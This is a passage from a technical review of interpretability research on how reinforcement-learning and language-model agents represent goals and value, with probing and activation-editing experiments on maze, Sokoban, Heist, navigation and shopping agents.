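An activation that encodes only the location would be the same in four of the five rows, although the value ranges from 0 to 6.56. It would change in the third row, where the value is the same as in the first. To compute the value, a network also needs the agent's position, the walls, the size of the reward and what the agent will do. The last row matters for this agent because the agent does ignore cheese that its channels clearly register.

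The cheese's location can still help predict value. In training, the reward for reaching the cheese was always 10, the agent nearly always reached it, and every episode began in the same corner. A probe given the cheese's location and the agent's position could therefore estimate value fairly well by learning typical route lengths.

The maze network also has a value head, which shares all but the last layer with the policy. As with the Sokoban agent, a linear probe on the last shared layer could therefore reproduce the value head's output exactly. It would be interesting to test whether the agent, at decision squares, turns toward the branch that the value head rates higher. The earlier post mentions work on the agreement between the policy and value heads but gives no results.

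### From the cheese's location to a direction

Later layers have to turn the cheese's location into a move, and at least part of the misgeneralisation seems to arise there. A follow-up analysis of the same network compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first move toward the cheese from up to right. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer added up to about 35 when the way to the cheese was up and to 10 or less otherwise.

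When the cheese was in its training region, a total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, this no longer held, but the agent still went up in about 95% of mazes with a total above 30. Channel 73 is similarly linked to moving right. In mazes with the cheese outside the training region and a high total in this channel, the agent went right 98% of the time, although the cheese lay that way in only 33% of the mazes and the corner did in the other 65%.

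Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%, so the channel does push the agent upward. This gain is weaker evidence about the cause of the misgeneralisation, because weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

A probe trained on the original mazes to predict the direction of the cheese could be almost perfect by using channel 121. Its label would be wrong, though, because the channel's output fits "the way to the corner" just as well in those mazes. Only mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions can distinguish the two.

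### Agents with several possible goals

A network with a single kind of goal can devote whole channels to it. A later study examined an agent that has to choose among several goals, trained with PPO on the Procgen game Heist. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, each opening a lock, and then reaches a gem. When the researchers placed each object in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze, the same channels responded to all four, but at different levels. Across an episode, the activations for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers.

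The activation level affected which object the agent pursued. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first only 52% of the time.

In this network, strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit. The activations around each object rise toward zero as the agent collects it. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross sent the agent into the fourth arm every time, even though nothing blocked the other three. Zero is within the normal range, which makes this test more convincing than the ones with large offsets.

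This marking looks more like a list of things to do than a record of where objects are. However, a key also disappears from the maze when the agent collects it, so the marking could simply follow what is visible. Expected return also rises as the agent completes its tasks, so a value probe could predict value well from the rising average alone, even though that average's role in the network is to mark places to visit.

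The researchers trained linear probes on this agent to predict its current target and the direction of its next move. In the third convolutional layer, the probes identified the target with 99.3% accuracy and the direction with 63.6%. In the second fully connected layer, which comes later in the network, the figures were 76.8% and 67.3%. The network thus seems to determine the target before the direction. The 99.3% is less impressive than it looks because the keys still on screen almost determine the next target.

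Choices between objects can also show how much each goal is worth to an agent, which its location cannot. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to find objects such as a red cross, some for one object and some for two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for every pair, and recorded which it reached first. They gave each object a score, with the probability of choosing A over B equal to

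$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object an agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

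The scores resemble the values of goals but, like a policy's logits, are determined only up to a constant. They also come from behaviour alone, so the network might not compute any such score. A probing experiment could look for one by placing objects with different scores in the same square of the same maze. Because the square would not change, a probe that predicted the score could not be relying on location. The experiment would still need controls for the objects' shapes and colours.

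### Probes for goal distance and direction

Researchers have trained probes for the goal's distance and direction on agents that navigate simulated buildings. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) compared two tasks. In ObjectNav, the agent has to find a named object, such as a bowl. In PointNav, it has to reach a point, and it receives the point's distance and direction as input at every step.

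Each agent had a recurrent layer of 512 activations that fed both a policy and a value output. The probes were gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method that sums the outputs of many small decision trees. All the agents followed the same routes through the rooms, set by a person who deliberately bumped into things and revisited places. This breaks some of the correlations that an agent's own efficient play would create.

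In ObjectNav, the more successful agent reached its target in 46% of episodes. Probes predicted the target's distance, direction and visibility better from this agent's activations than from those of a weaker agent or of two networks with untrained recurrent layers, so training had added information about the target. In PointNav, the probes did well even on untrained networks, because the input contained the target's location. When the researchers replaced that input with noise, the probes could no longer predict the location.

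Dwivedi and colleagues then tested whether the agents depend on the activations that the probes relied on most. They fixed selected activations at their average values, which removes the information carried by their changes over time. In ObjectNav, fixing the ten activations most useful for predicting whether the target was visible made the agent's routes much less efficient, while fixing 50 random ones made little difference. In PointNav, fixing six activations related to the target's distance drastically reduced performance. This is good evidence that the agents need information about the target. However, random activations are a lenient comparison, because a probe tends to pick activations that vary a lot, and fixing those may do more damage whatever they encode.

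Language models that act as agents in grid worlds also encode a rough map of the grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes labelled the goal's true cell as "goal" in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size. But they often gave neighbouring cells the same label, so these percentages don't measure how precisely the probes located the goal. When limited to a single cell, the probes were off by less than two steps on average, even on 15×15 grids.

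*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) gives the most direct test of how an agent represents a goal's location, because its agent stores that location in a known place. The paper first trained a network to track its own position from its movements. Some of the network's units came to resemble grid cells, neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations. A second, recurrent network chose the agent's moves and estimated value. It received the first network's current activations and a copy of those from the last time the agent reached the goal.

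The researchers replaced the stored copy with activations from another location. The agent walked straight there and circled the empty spot. Like the false peak in channel 55, this changed the goal location the agent acted on but didn't stop it from pursuing the goal.

Probes on the second network recovered the straight-line distance and direction to the goal more accurately than probes on a comparison agent whose position code imitated place cells, neurons that fire at a single location. The paper's *Supplemental Information* (2018) also reports tests of whether the decoded quantities mattered for behaviour. The agent's next steps toward the goal were less accurate in episodes where the probes made larger errors, but the correlation was about 0.22 in size, which accounts for only 5% of the variation. The researchers also trained agents with 25% of the units in the stored goal code silenced.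 Silencing the units most like grid cells gave an average score of 126 and a correlation of 0.38 between decoded and true distance, compared with 153 and 0.45 when the silenced units were chosen at random.

Distance to the goal is hard to separate from value in this agent. On a maze larger than any it had trained on, its value estimate closely followed the straight-line distance, so a probe for one would largely recover the other. Swapping in a false goal location probably changes both the value estimate and the direction of travel, so the experiment can't show whether the agent uses the value estimate to steer.

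## Testing whether decoded value drives action selection

To test whether an agent uses value, a researcher has to change the value information and leave everything else alone. Swapping in a false goal location does not do this. Researchers can try to do it by removing the decoded information and checking whether behaviour gets worse, or by altering it and checking whether behaviour changes to match. So far they have applied both methods mostly to plans and hidden states, which are easier to label than value.

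### Removing the information

The simplest removal deletes one direction from the activations. If d is a direction of length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

Every edited set of activations has a coordinate of 0 along d, so a probe that reads only d gives the same output for every input.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used this edit on language models that play repeated two-player games. The players switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time when they could message each other before each move, and 63.8% of the time when they could not. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team found a direction in two of the models that separates cooperative messages from selfish ones. Deleting it whenever the model chose an action made the model switch more often. One changed action affects everything the players see afterwards,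 so the team ran whole new games and compared each with an unedited game with the same random seed. Tests on game-playing agents also need to compare whole games, because a single wrong push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable.

Deleting a direction d sets the coordinate along it to 0, which can also disrupt the network regardless of what information d carries. If that coordinate normally lies between 4 and 6, the network has never processed a 0 there. Setting the coordinate to its average, 5, removes the same information and stays within the usual range.

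Suppose the left branch of the fork has a reward of 3 at a distance equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, and the right branch has a reward of 1 one step away. An agent that compares the two values earns 1.48 on average. If a researcher fixes its estimate of the left branch at the average, 1.32, the agent always goes left, because 1.32 is more than 1. It is then wrong at nine of the twenty distances, but its average return falls by only 11%, to 1.32. A removal test is therefore more informative if it checks whether the agent's choice still depends on the distance, rather than only measuring the return.

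Even that check does not distinguish value from distance. A network that goes left whenever the distance is 11 or less would respond the same way if the edit fixed its distance signal at the average, 10.5. Changing the information allows more specific predictions than removing it.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's reading

A linear probe with weights p outputs h·p for activations h, plus a constant that does not matter here. To test whether the network uses what the probe decodes, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the activations h′ closest to h that raise the probe's output to a chosen level α.

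Any change to h has a part along p and a part at right angles to p. The second part leaves the probe's output alone, because its product with p is 0, but it makes the edit longer. The shortest edit therefore has the form c·p for some number c. The output becomes h·p + c|p|², and setting this equal to α gives c = (α − h·p)/|p|². If the output is already above α, no edit is needed. The result is

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{|p|^2}$$

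With weights p = (3, 4) and activations h = (1, 1), for example, the output is 7. Adding c · p to h raises the output to 32 when c = 25/25 = 1, so the new activations are (4, 5) and the edit has length 5. Reaching 32 by changing only the first activation would require increasing it by about 8.3.

The formula makes a large edit where the probe's output is far below α and none where the output is already high enough. For probes with several categories, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the outputs for the other categories to 0. They had to choose α by trial and error, because high values made the agent act at random and low ones had no effect.

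Any large enough disturbance can change an action, so the researcher repeats the test with an edit of the same length in a random direction. With n activations, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√n along p. The Sokoban probes read 192 activations for each square, so a random edit moves the probe's output about 7% as far as the intended edit does. If the two edits change the action equally often, the effect comes from the disturbance rather than from the information the probe reads.

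A random direction can be too weak a control for an edit along the value probe's direction. A network's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and edits along most of the low-variance directions may have little effect on later layers. An edit of equal length along a different probe's direction is a stricter control.

### Box plans and agent plans in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues tested four probes on their Sokoban agent. Two predict the direction of the next move off a given square, one for boxes and one for the agent. The other two predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next. The team measured each probe's F1 on hard levels, then edited the activations and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

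| Probe | F1 | Action changed as intended | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In these results, how well a feature can be decoded does not closely track how much the policy uses it. The F1 score for box directions is only 14 points higher than for agent directions, but edits to box directions worked seven times as often. The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but edits along it worked slightly less often.

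The last column comes from a more lenient test. The team noticed that the agent tended to resist edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end, so they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a dead end. The higher figures do not confirm that dead ends explain the failures, though, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The same calculation reproduces the other three figures to within one percentage point.

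The edits may also have failed because the team edited the activations only for the square where the box, target or agent was at the time. The activations for the rest of the board still encoded the old plan, so the network had contradictory information. When two routes were equally good, an edit could commit the agent to one of them. When the edit favoured a worse route, the network usually went back to a better plan once the editing stopped.

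### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues edited whole routes in a separately trained agent with the same architecture. They designed levels with a short route and a long one and tried to make the agent take the long one. In 200 levels, the agent had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, and in another 200, it had to push a box to a target.

They edited the agent by adding a probe's weights to the activations at a square, without adjusting for the existing activations. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the long route's direction to the first square of that route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The control used random weights of similar size.

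| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did surprisingly well in some cases, and their success varied widely between sets of random weights. Disturbing every square of the short route at every step may be enough to spoil it, whatever the added numbers mean. Without this control, the 56.2% for box routes in the first layer would look much more impressive.

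Edits to the agent's own route worked more than 90% of the time here, compared with 7.1% in the other study. Differences between the levels probably explain much of the gap. On hard levels, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, so the box's planned path determines where the agent goes. In the designed levels, the agent had to walk a long way before pushing a box, so its own planned path mattered.

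The experiment shows that the agent follows the plan the probes decode, but not how it ranks plans. The agent took the long route even though it has a lower return. An agent that ignores return would do this, but so would one that compares returns, if marking the short route "never" made that route look unavailable.

### Choosing the stronger path

In later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues looked more closely at how their network chooses between plans. In 10,000 situations, they edited the channels that mark planned moves and counted how often the agent switched to an alternative action.

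| Channels edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movements | 88.1% |
| Box movements | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | 53.2% |

Success rates are highest for edits to channels that encode only the next action. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the edit was close to the output, so changing the action is not by itself evidence about value.

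The competition between paths does resemble a comparison of action values in one way, because a path weakens when an obstacle makes it impossible. To test this, the team forced the negative activations that walls produce to be positive. The neighbouring part of the path then no longer weakened in 85% of the cases tested in channels for distant moves, and in 49% of those in channels for imminent ones. In one level where the network would otherwise have backtracked, it drew a path straight through a wall.

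Taufeeque and colleagues also removed the connections through which the channels for "down" and "right" suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active, so the network uses these connections to choose between them. When two paths are equally strong, the network chooses "down" over "right" because the "down" channels reinforce themselves more, though this preference has no basis in the reward.

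Path strength is still a poor match for return. The earlier test with two partly drawn paths showed that the network can choose a path of 13 squares over one of 7. On boards much larger than those used in training, activations fade as a path grows. This resembles discounting, but it makes the network fail to complete long paths, and multiplying the weights that maintain those paths by 1.2 let it solve some of the larger levels it had failed.

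Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path activations as a learned value function that differs from the training reward. That description is reasonable if "value" means any score that decides between options. If it means expected return, the network uses a different criterion, which usually favors the same option because short paths connect first.

### When the state is decodable but reward stays low

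The Sokoban agent plays well, so its plan is at least useful. But the agents Allchin trained to steer hidden state machines can encode the relevant information and still play badly. Allchin divided each agent's success rate by the best achievable rate, so a score of 1 means optimal play.

On 47 of the 153 randomly generated machines, a linear probe could decode the state fairly well, but on 21 of those the agents earned less than 85% of the optimum. In a separate task, where the last four symbols had to be 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 41% of the optimum.

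An agent that earns low reward may be ignoring the state or using it badly. To test whether the agent used the state, Allchin edited the activations along the decoded state's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one the new state called for. The control was a random edit of the same length.

| Agents | Edits toward another state | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with an extra loss that predicts the state (seven agents) | 32% to 68% | 0% to 21% |
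| Trained on reward alone, sequence must end in 101 (five agents) | 4% to 47% | 4% to 7% |

In the second group, two of the five agents responded no more than they did to random edits, and three responded clearly more. All five had the same task and training method and differed only in their random starting points. One trained agent can therefore use a decodable state that another apparently does not, so testing a single network is not enough to settle the question for a whole type of agent.

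Allchin found a similar mismatch in a language model with 3 billion parameters that had to keep a running count modulo 7. Late in one training run, the model's reward fell to 6% of the optimum, below the 18% that random play earns. A probe could still decode the count with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with at most 0.20 by chance.

These edits test whether the agent uses the state, which is different from using value. In the parity task, the agent earns 1 if the sequence contains an even number of 1s, and it controls each symbol with probability 0.5. With one symbol left, the chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whether the count so far is odd or even, and the same holds with any larger number of symbols left. The agent has to know the state to choose the last symbol correctly, but the two states have the same value, so a value probe would not distinguish them. An edit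 to the state should still flip the action.

### Raising the value of one option

At the fork with a reward of 3 four steps to the left and a reward of 1 one step to the right, the branches are worth 2.19 and 1. If an agent chooses by comparing these values, adding 5 to both won't change its choice, because only the difference matters. So if a researcher pushes the activations along a direction for V(s) and behaviour doesn't change, the result doesn't show whether the agent compares values. To test that, the edit has to raise the value of one branch relative to the other.

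Each branch needs its own probe. Starting from the same saved state, the researcher forces the agent down each branch in turn and uses the two returns as labels. The sizes and distances of the two rewards should vary independently in the training data, because otherwise the two probes learn nearly the same direction.

When the probes for two branches point in similar directions, an edit that changes one reading also changes the other. Suppose the weight vectors of the right-branch and left-branch probes have equal length and a cosine of 0.9 between them. The smallest edit that raises the right-hand reading by 1 then raises the left-hand reading by 0.9, so the gap between them shrinks by only 0.1. Closing the gap of 1.19 would mean raising the right-hand reading by about 11.9, far beyond any value the agent has seen.

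To avoid this, the researcher can require the left-hand reading to stay fixed. Only the part of p_R at right angles to p_L is then available:

$$u = p_R - \frac{p_R \cdot p_L}{|p_L|^2}\, p_L, \qquad h' = h + \Delta\, \frac{u}{|u|^2}$$

where Δ is the intended rise in the right-hand value. The edit now has to be 2.3 times as long as an unrestricted one for the same Δ, but the gap closes by the full amount. If the two directions are at right angles to begin with, the restriction costs nothing.

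At the fork, the agent should switch to the right branch once that branch's edited value exceeds the value of the left branch. This threshold depends on how far away the left reward is.

| Steps to the left reward of 3 | Value of the left branch | Change in the right-hand value at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | +2.00 |
| 4 | 2.19 | +1.19 |
| 8 | 1.43 | +0.43 |
| 12 | 0.94 | −0.06 |

In the last row the agent already goes right, so lowering the right-hand value by more than 0.06 should send it left. A partly random policy will switch gradually, choosing left and right equally often at the switching point in the table. Varying the actual size of the right-hand reward gives a curve of choice against value, and an edit that truly changes value should reproduce that curve.

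An edit could match these predictions by directly raising the score of the action "turn right", because that score competes with the score for turning left. To rule this out, the researcher can fit the probes at forks where the near reward lies to the right and test them at forks where it lies straight ahead. An edit to the branch's value should send the agent ahead, while an edit that only raises the score of "turn right" should send it into the wall. The researcher can also start the agent a few steps before the fork, where both branches require the same move and raising either branch's value should not change the agent's action.

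Distance is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. If the left reward were always 3, its distance would determine its value, and distance and value would have the same switch point. The test therefore has to vary both size and distance, so that rewards at different distances can have the same value. For example, a reward of 3 four steps away and a reward of 2.43 two steps away are both worth 2.19.

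### A test of action values in language agents

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to this design in *Represented but Not Used*. They studied three language models, with 7, 20 and 32 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model moves through a 5×5 grid and sees only the neighbouring cells. In the other, it shops on a simulated website.

In the grid, a linear probe learned to predict the agent's distance from the goal after each of the four moves, given the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, the team estimated the value of clicking on each product by letting the model continue 40 times after the click, and a probe learned to predict which of two products was worth more. The probes picked the better action in many situations where the model picked a worse one. The table shows how often the probe's choice differed from the model's.

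| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34% to 58% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Shop | 40% to 44% | 8% to 13% |

Luo and colleagues call this value–policy dissociation. The grid figures are harder to interpret because their target is the value under perfect play rather than the model's own return. The smallest model reached the goal in only 13% of grids and went back and forth in 81%, so its own return could easily be no higher after a move that is better under perfect play than after a worse one. The shop labels avoid this problem because they come from the model's own continuations.

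The team then tried to make the models act on the decoded values. In the shop, they edited the activations for two products in opposite directions, which changes the difference between them, as the fork requires. Edits along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. They had more success with a method that runs the probe in reverse, predicting how the activations change when the value changes:

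$$\Delta h \approx B\, \Delta v$$

Here Δv is the difference in value between two situations, Δh is the difference in activations, and the matrix B is fitted to many such pairs. To raise a value by a chosen amount, the method adds the change in activations that B predicts. These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently than shuffled or random edits of the same size, mainly in later layers. When a probe chose which action to favour and this method edited the activations, the largest model's average shopping reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

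The second method still does not isolate value. In the grid, the pairs differ in whether a cell is blocked, so the fitted change includes the apparent presence of a wall. A model could turn away from a cell that looks blocked without comparing any values. In the shop, higher-value products also match the request better, so the edit may make a product look like a better match. Similarly, editing the cheese's apparent location changed the maze agent's route without showing the value the agent assigned to the cheese.

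### Activations the network never produces

An edit can put a network into an internal state that never arises in normal play, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. One way to address this is activation patching, which copies in activations from a second run on a different input, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) scores the effect of a patch on a robot's movement, where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it made the robot's path match the second run's.

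Copying only the coordinate along the supposed value direction is a sharper test than copying the full activation from another fork, which would also transfer the reward's size and distance. Suppose the left reward is 3 and four steps away, and the right reward is 2.3 and one step away. The left branch is worth 2.19, so the agent goes right. We then copy the coordinate from a fork where the left reward is 2.43 and two steps away. If the coordinate holds value, the agent still goes right, because that left branch is also worth 2.19. If it holds distance, the network combines a size of 3 with a distance of two steps, which makes the left branch worth 2.7, and the agent goes left.

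Another reply is to keep edited activations close to normal ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists methods that estimate the set of activations a model usually produces and move edited activations back toward it. These methods could also undo part of the intended change, so the researcher has to check the probe's reading afterwards.

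In a recurrent network, the researcher can also make a single edit and test whether the network carries it forward. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does this with a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. Liu and Chen changed an object's velocity in the network's 192 activations once, then let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input. The predictions followed the new velocity, and the edit passed comparisons with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Edits to an object's position failed this kind of check. For a value edit at the fork, a wrong-target control would change the value of a third branch, which should not affect the choice between the first two.

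### Information stored in several places

If a network stores the same information in several places, removing or changing one copy may have no effect even if the network uses that information. A negative result from editing one layer is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. A stronger test is to edit all the layers and positions where a probe succeeds, then fit a new probe to check that the information is gone. Some removal methods repeat this cycle until no linear probe does better than chance. Even then, information in a nonlinear form can survive, and later layers may recompute the value from the sizes and distances of the rewards.

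The Sokoban network has many channels for each direction of movement, which could be copies of one another. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels' importance by zeroing what a channel carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute the rest from the current screen. This removes stored plans without leaving the channel blank. Zeroing all 59 path channels this way cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Zeroing a random 37 of them cut the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not hold paths.

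Losing 37 of the 59 path channels did about 72% as much damage as losing all 59, so most of these channels have separate functions. For example, the team found that some hold moves due within about 10 steps and others hold later ones, which lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square.

### A direction the network does not read

A probe's weights show how best to read a quantity from the activations, which may differ from how the activations change with that quantity. Suppose one activation is x₁ = v + n, where v is the value and n is unrelated, and another is x₂ = n. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂ = v. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to x₁ and subtracts 0.5 from x₂, whereas a real rise of 1 in value adds 1 to x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. If a later layer uses x₁ for value and x₂ for something else, the edit gives it half the intended change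 in value and a false signal about n.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models. They compared a range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto \left(\Sigma_W + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ_W describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction corrects for that variation, as a good probe does. With a large λ, it approaches Δμ itself, the direction in which the activations differ on average. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that best changed the models' behaviour lay closer to Δμ than the best probe did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested.

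Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that stronger edits would not score better just by causing more disruption. In a policy network, the side effect can be measured as the change in action probabilities in the corridor, where the best action is the same whatever the value. Candidate value directions can then be scaled to have the same effect in the corridor and compared at the fork.

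The Sokoban results fit the same explanation. Editing the agent-movement channels directly worked 53.2% of the time, but editing along the agent-direction probe worked only 20.7% of the time on a comparable test. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes' use of channels that only correlate with the plan. The 20.7% success rate is therefore too low a measure of how much the network uses the information.

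Fitting an edit to behaviour avoids the problem, but the edit is then no longer tied to value. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a small grid with two routes to a goal, much like the fork, and tries to change the route that a trained policy prefers. Its method finds the edit by following the gradient of a behavioural objective. Some of its baselines instead contrast activations from successful runs along the two routes, labelling every step of a run with its route. This contrast may mostly encode the agent's position. Either kind of edit could change the route in an agent that never computes value, so a researcher would still have to check that the size of edit needed to switch routes depends on what the other route is worth.
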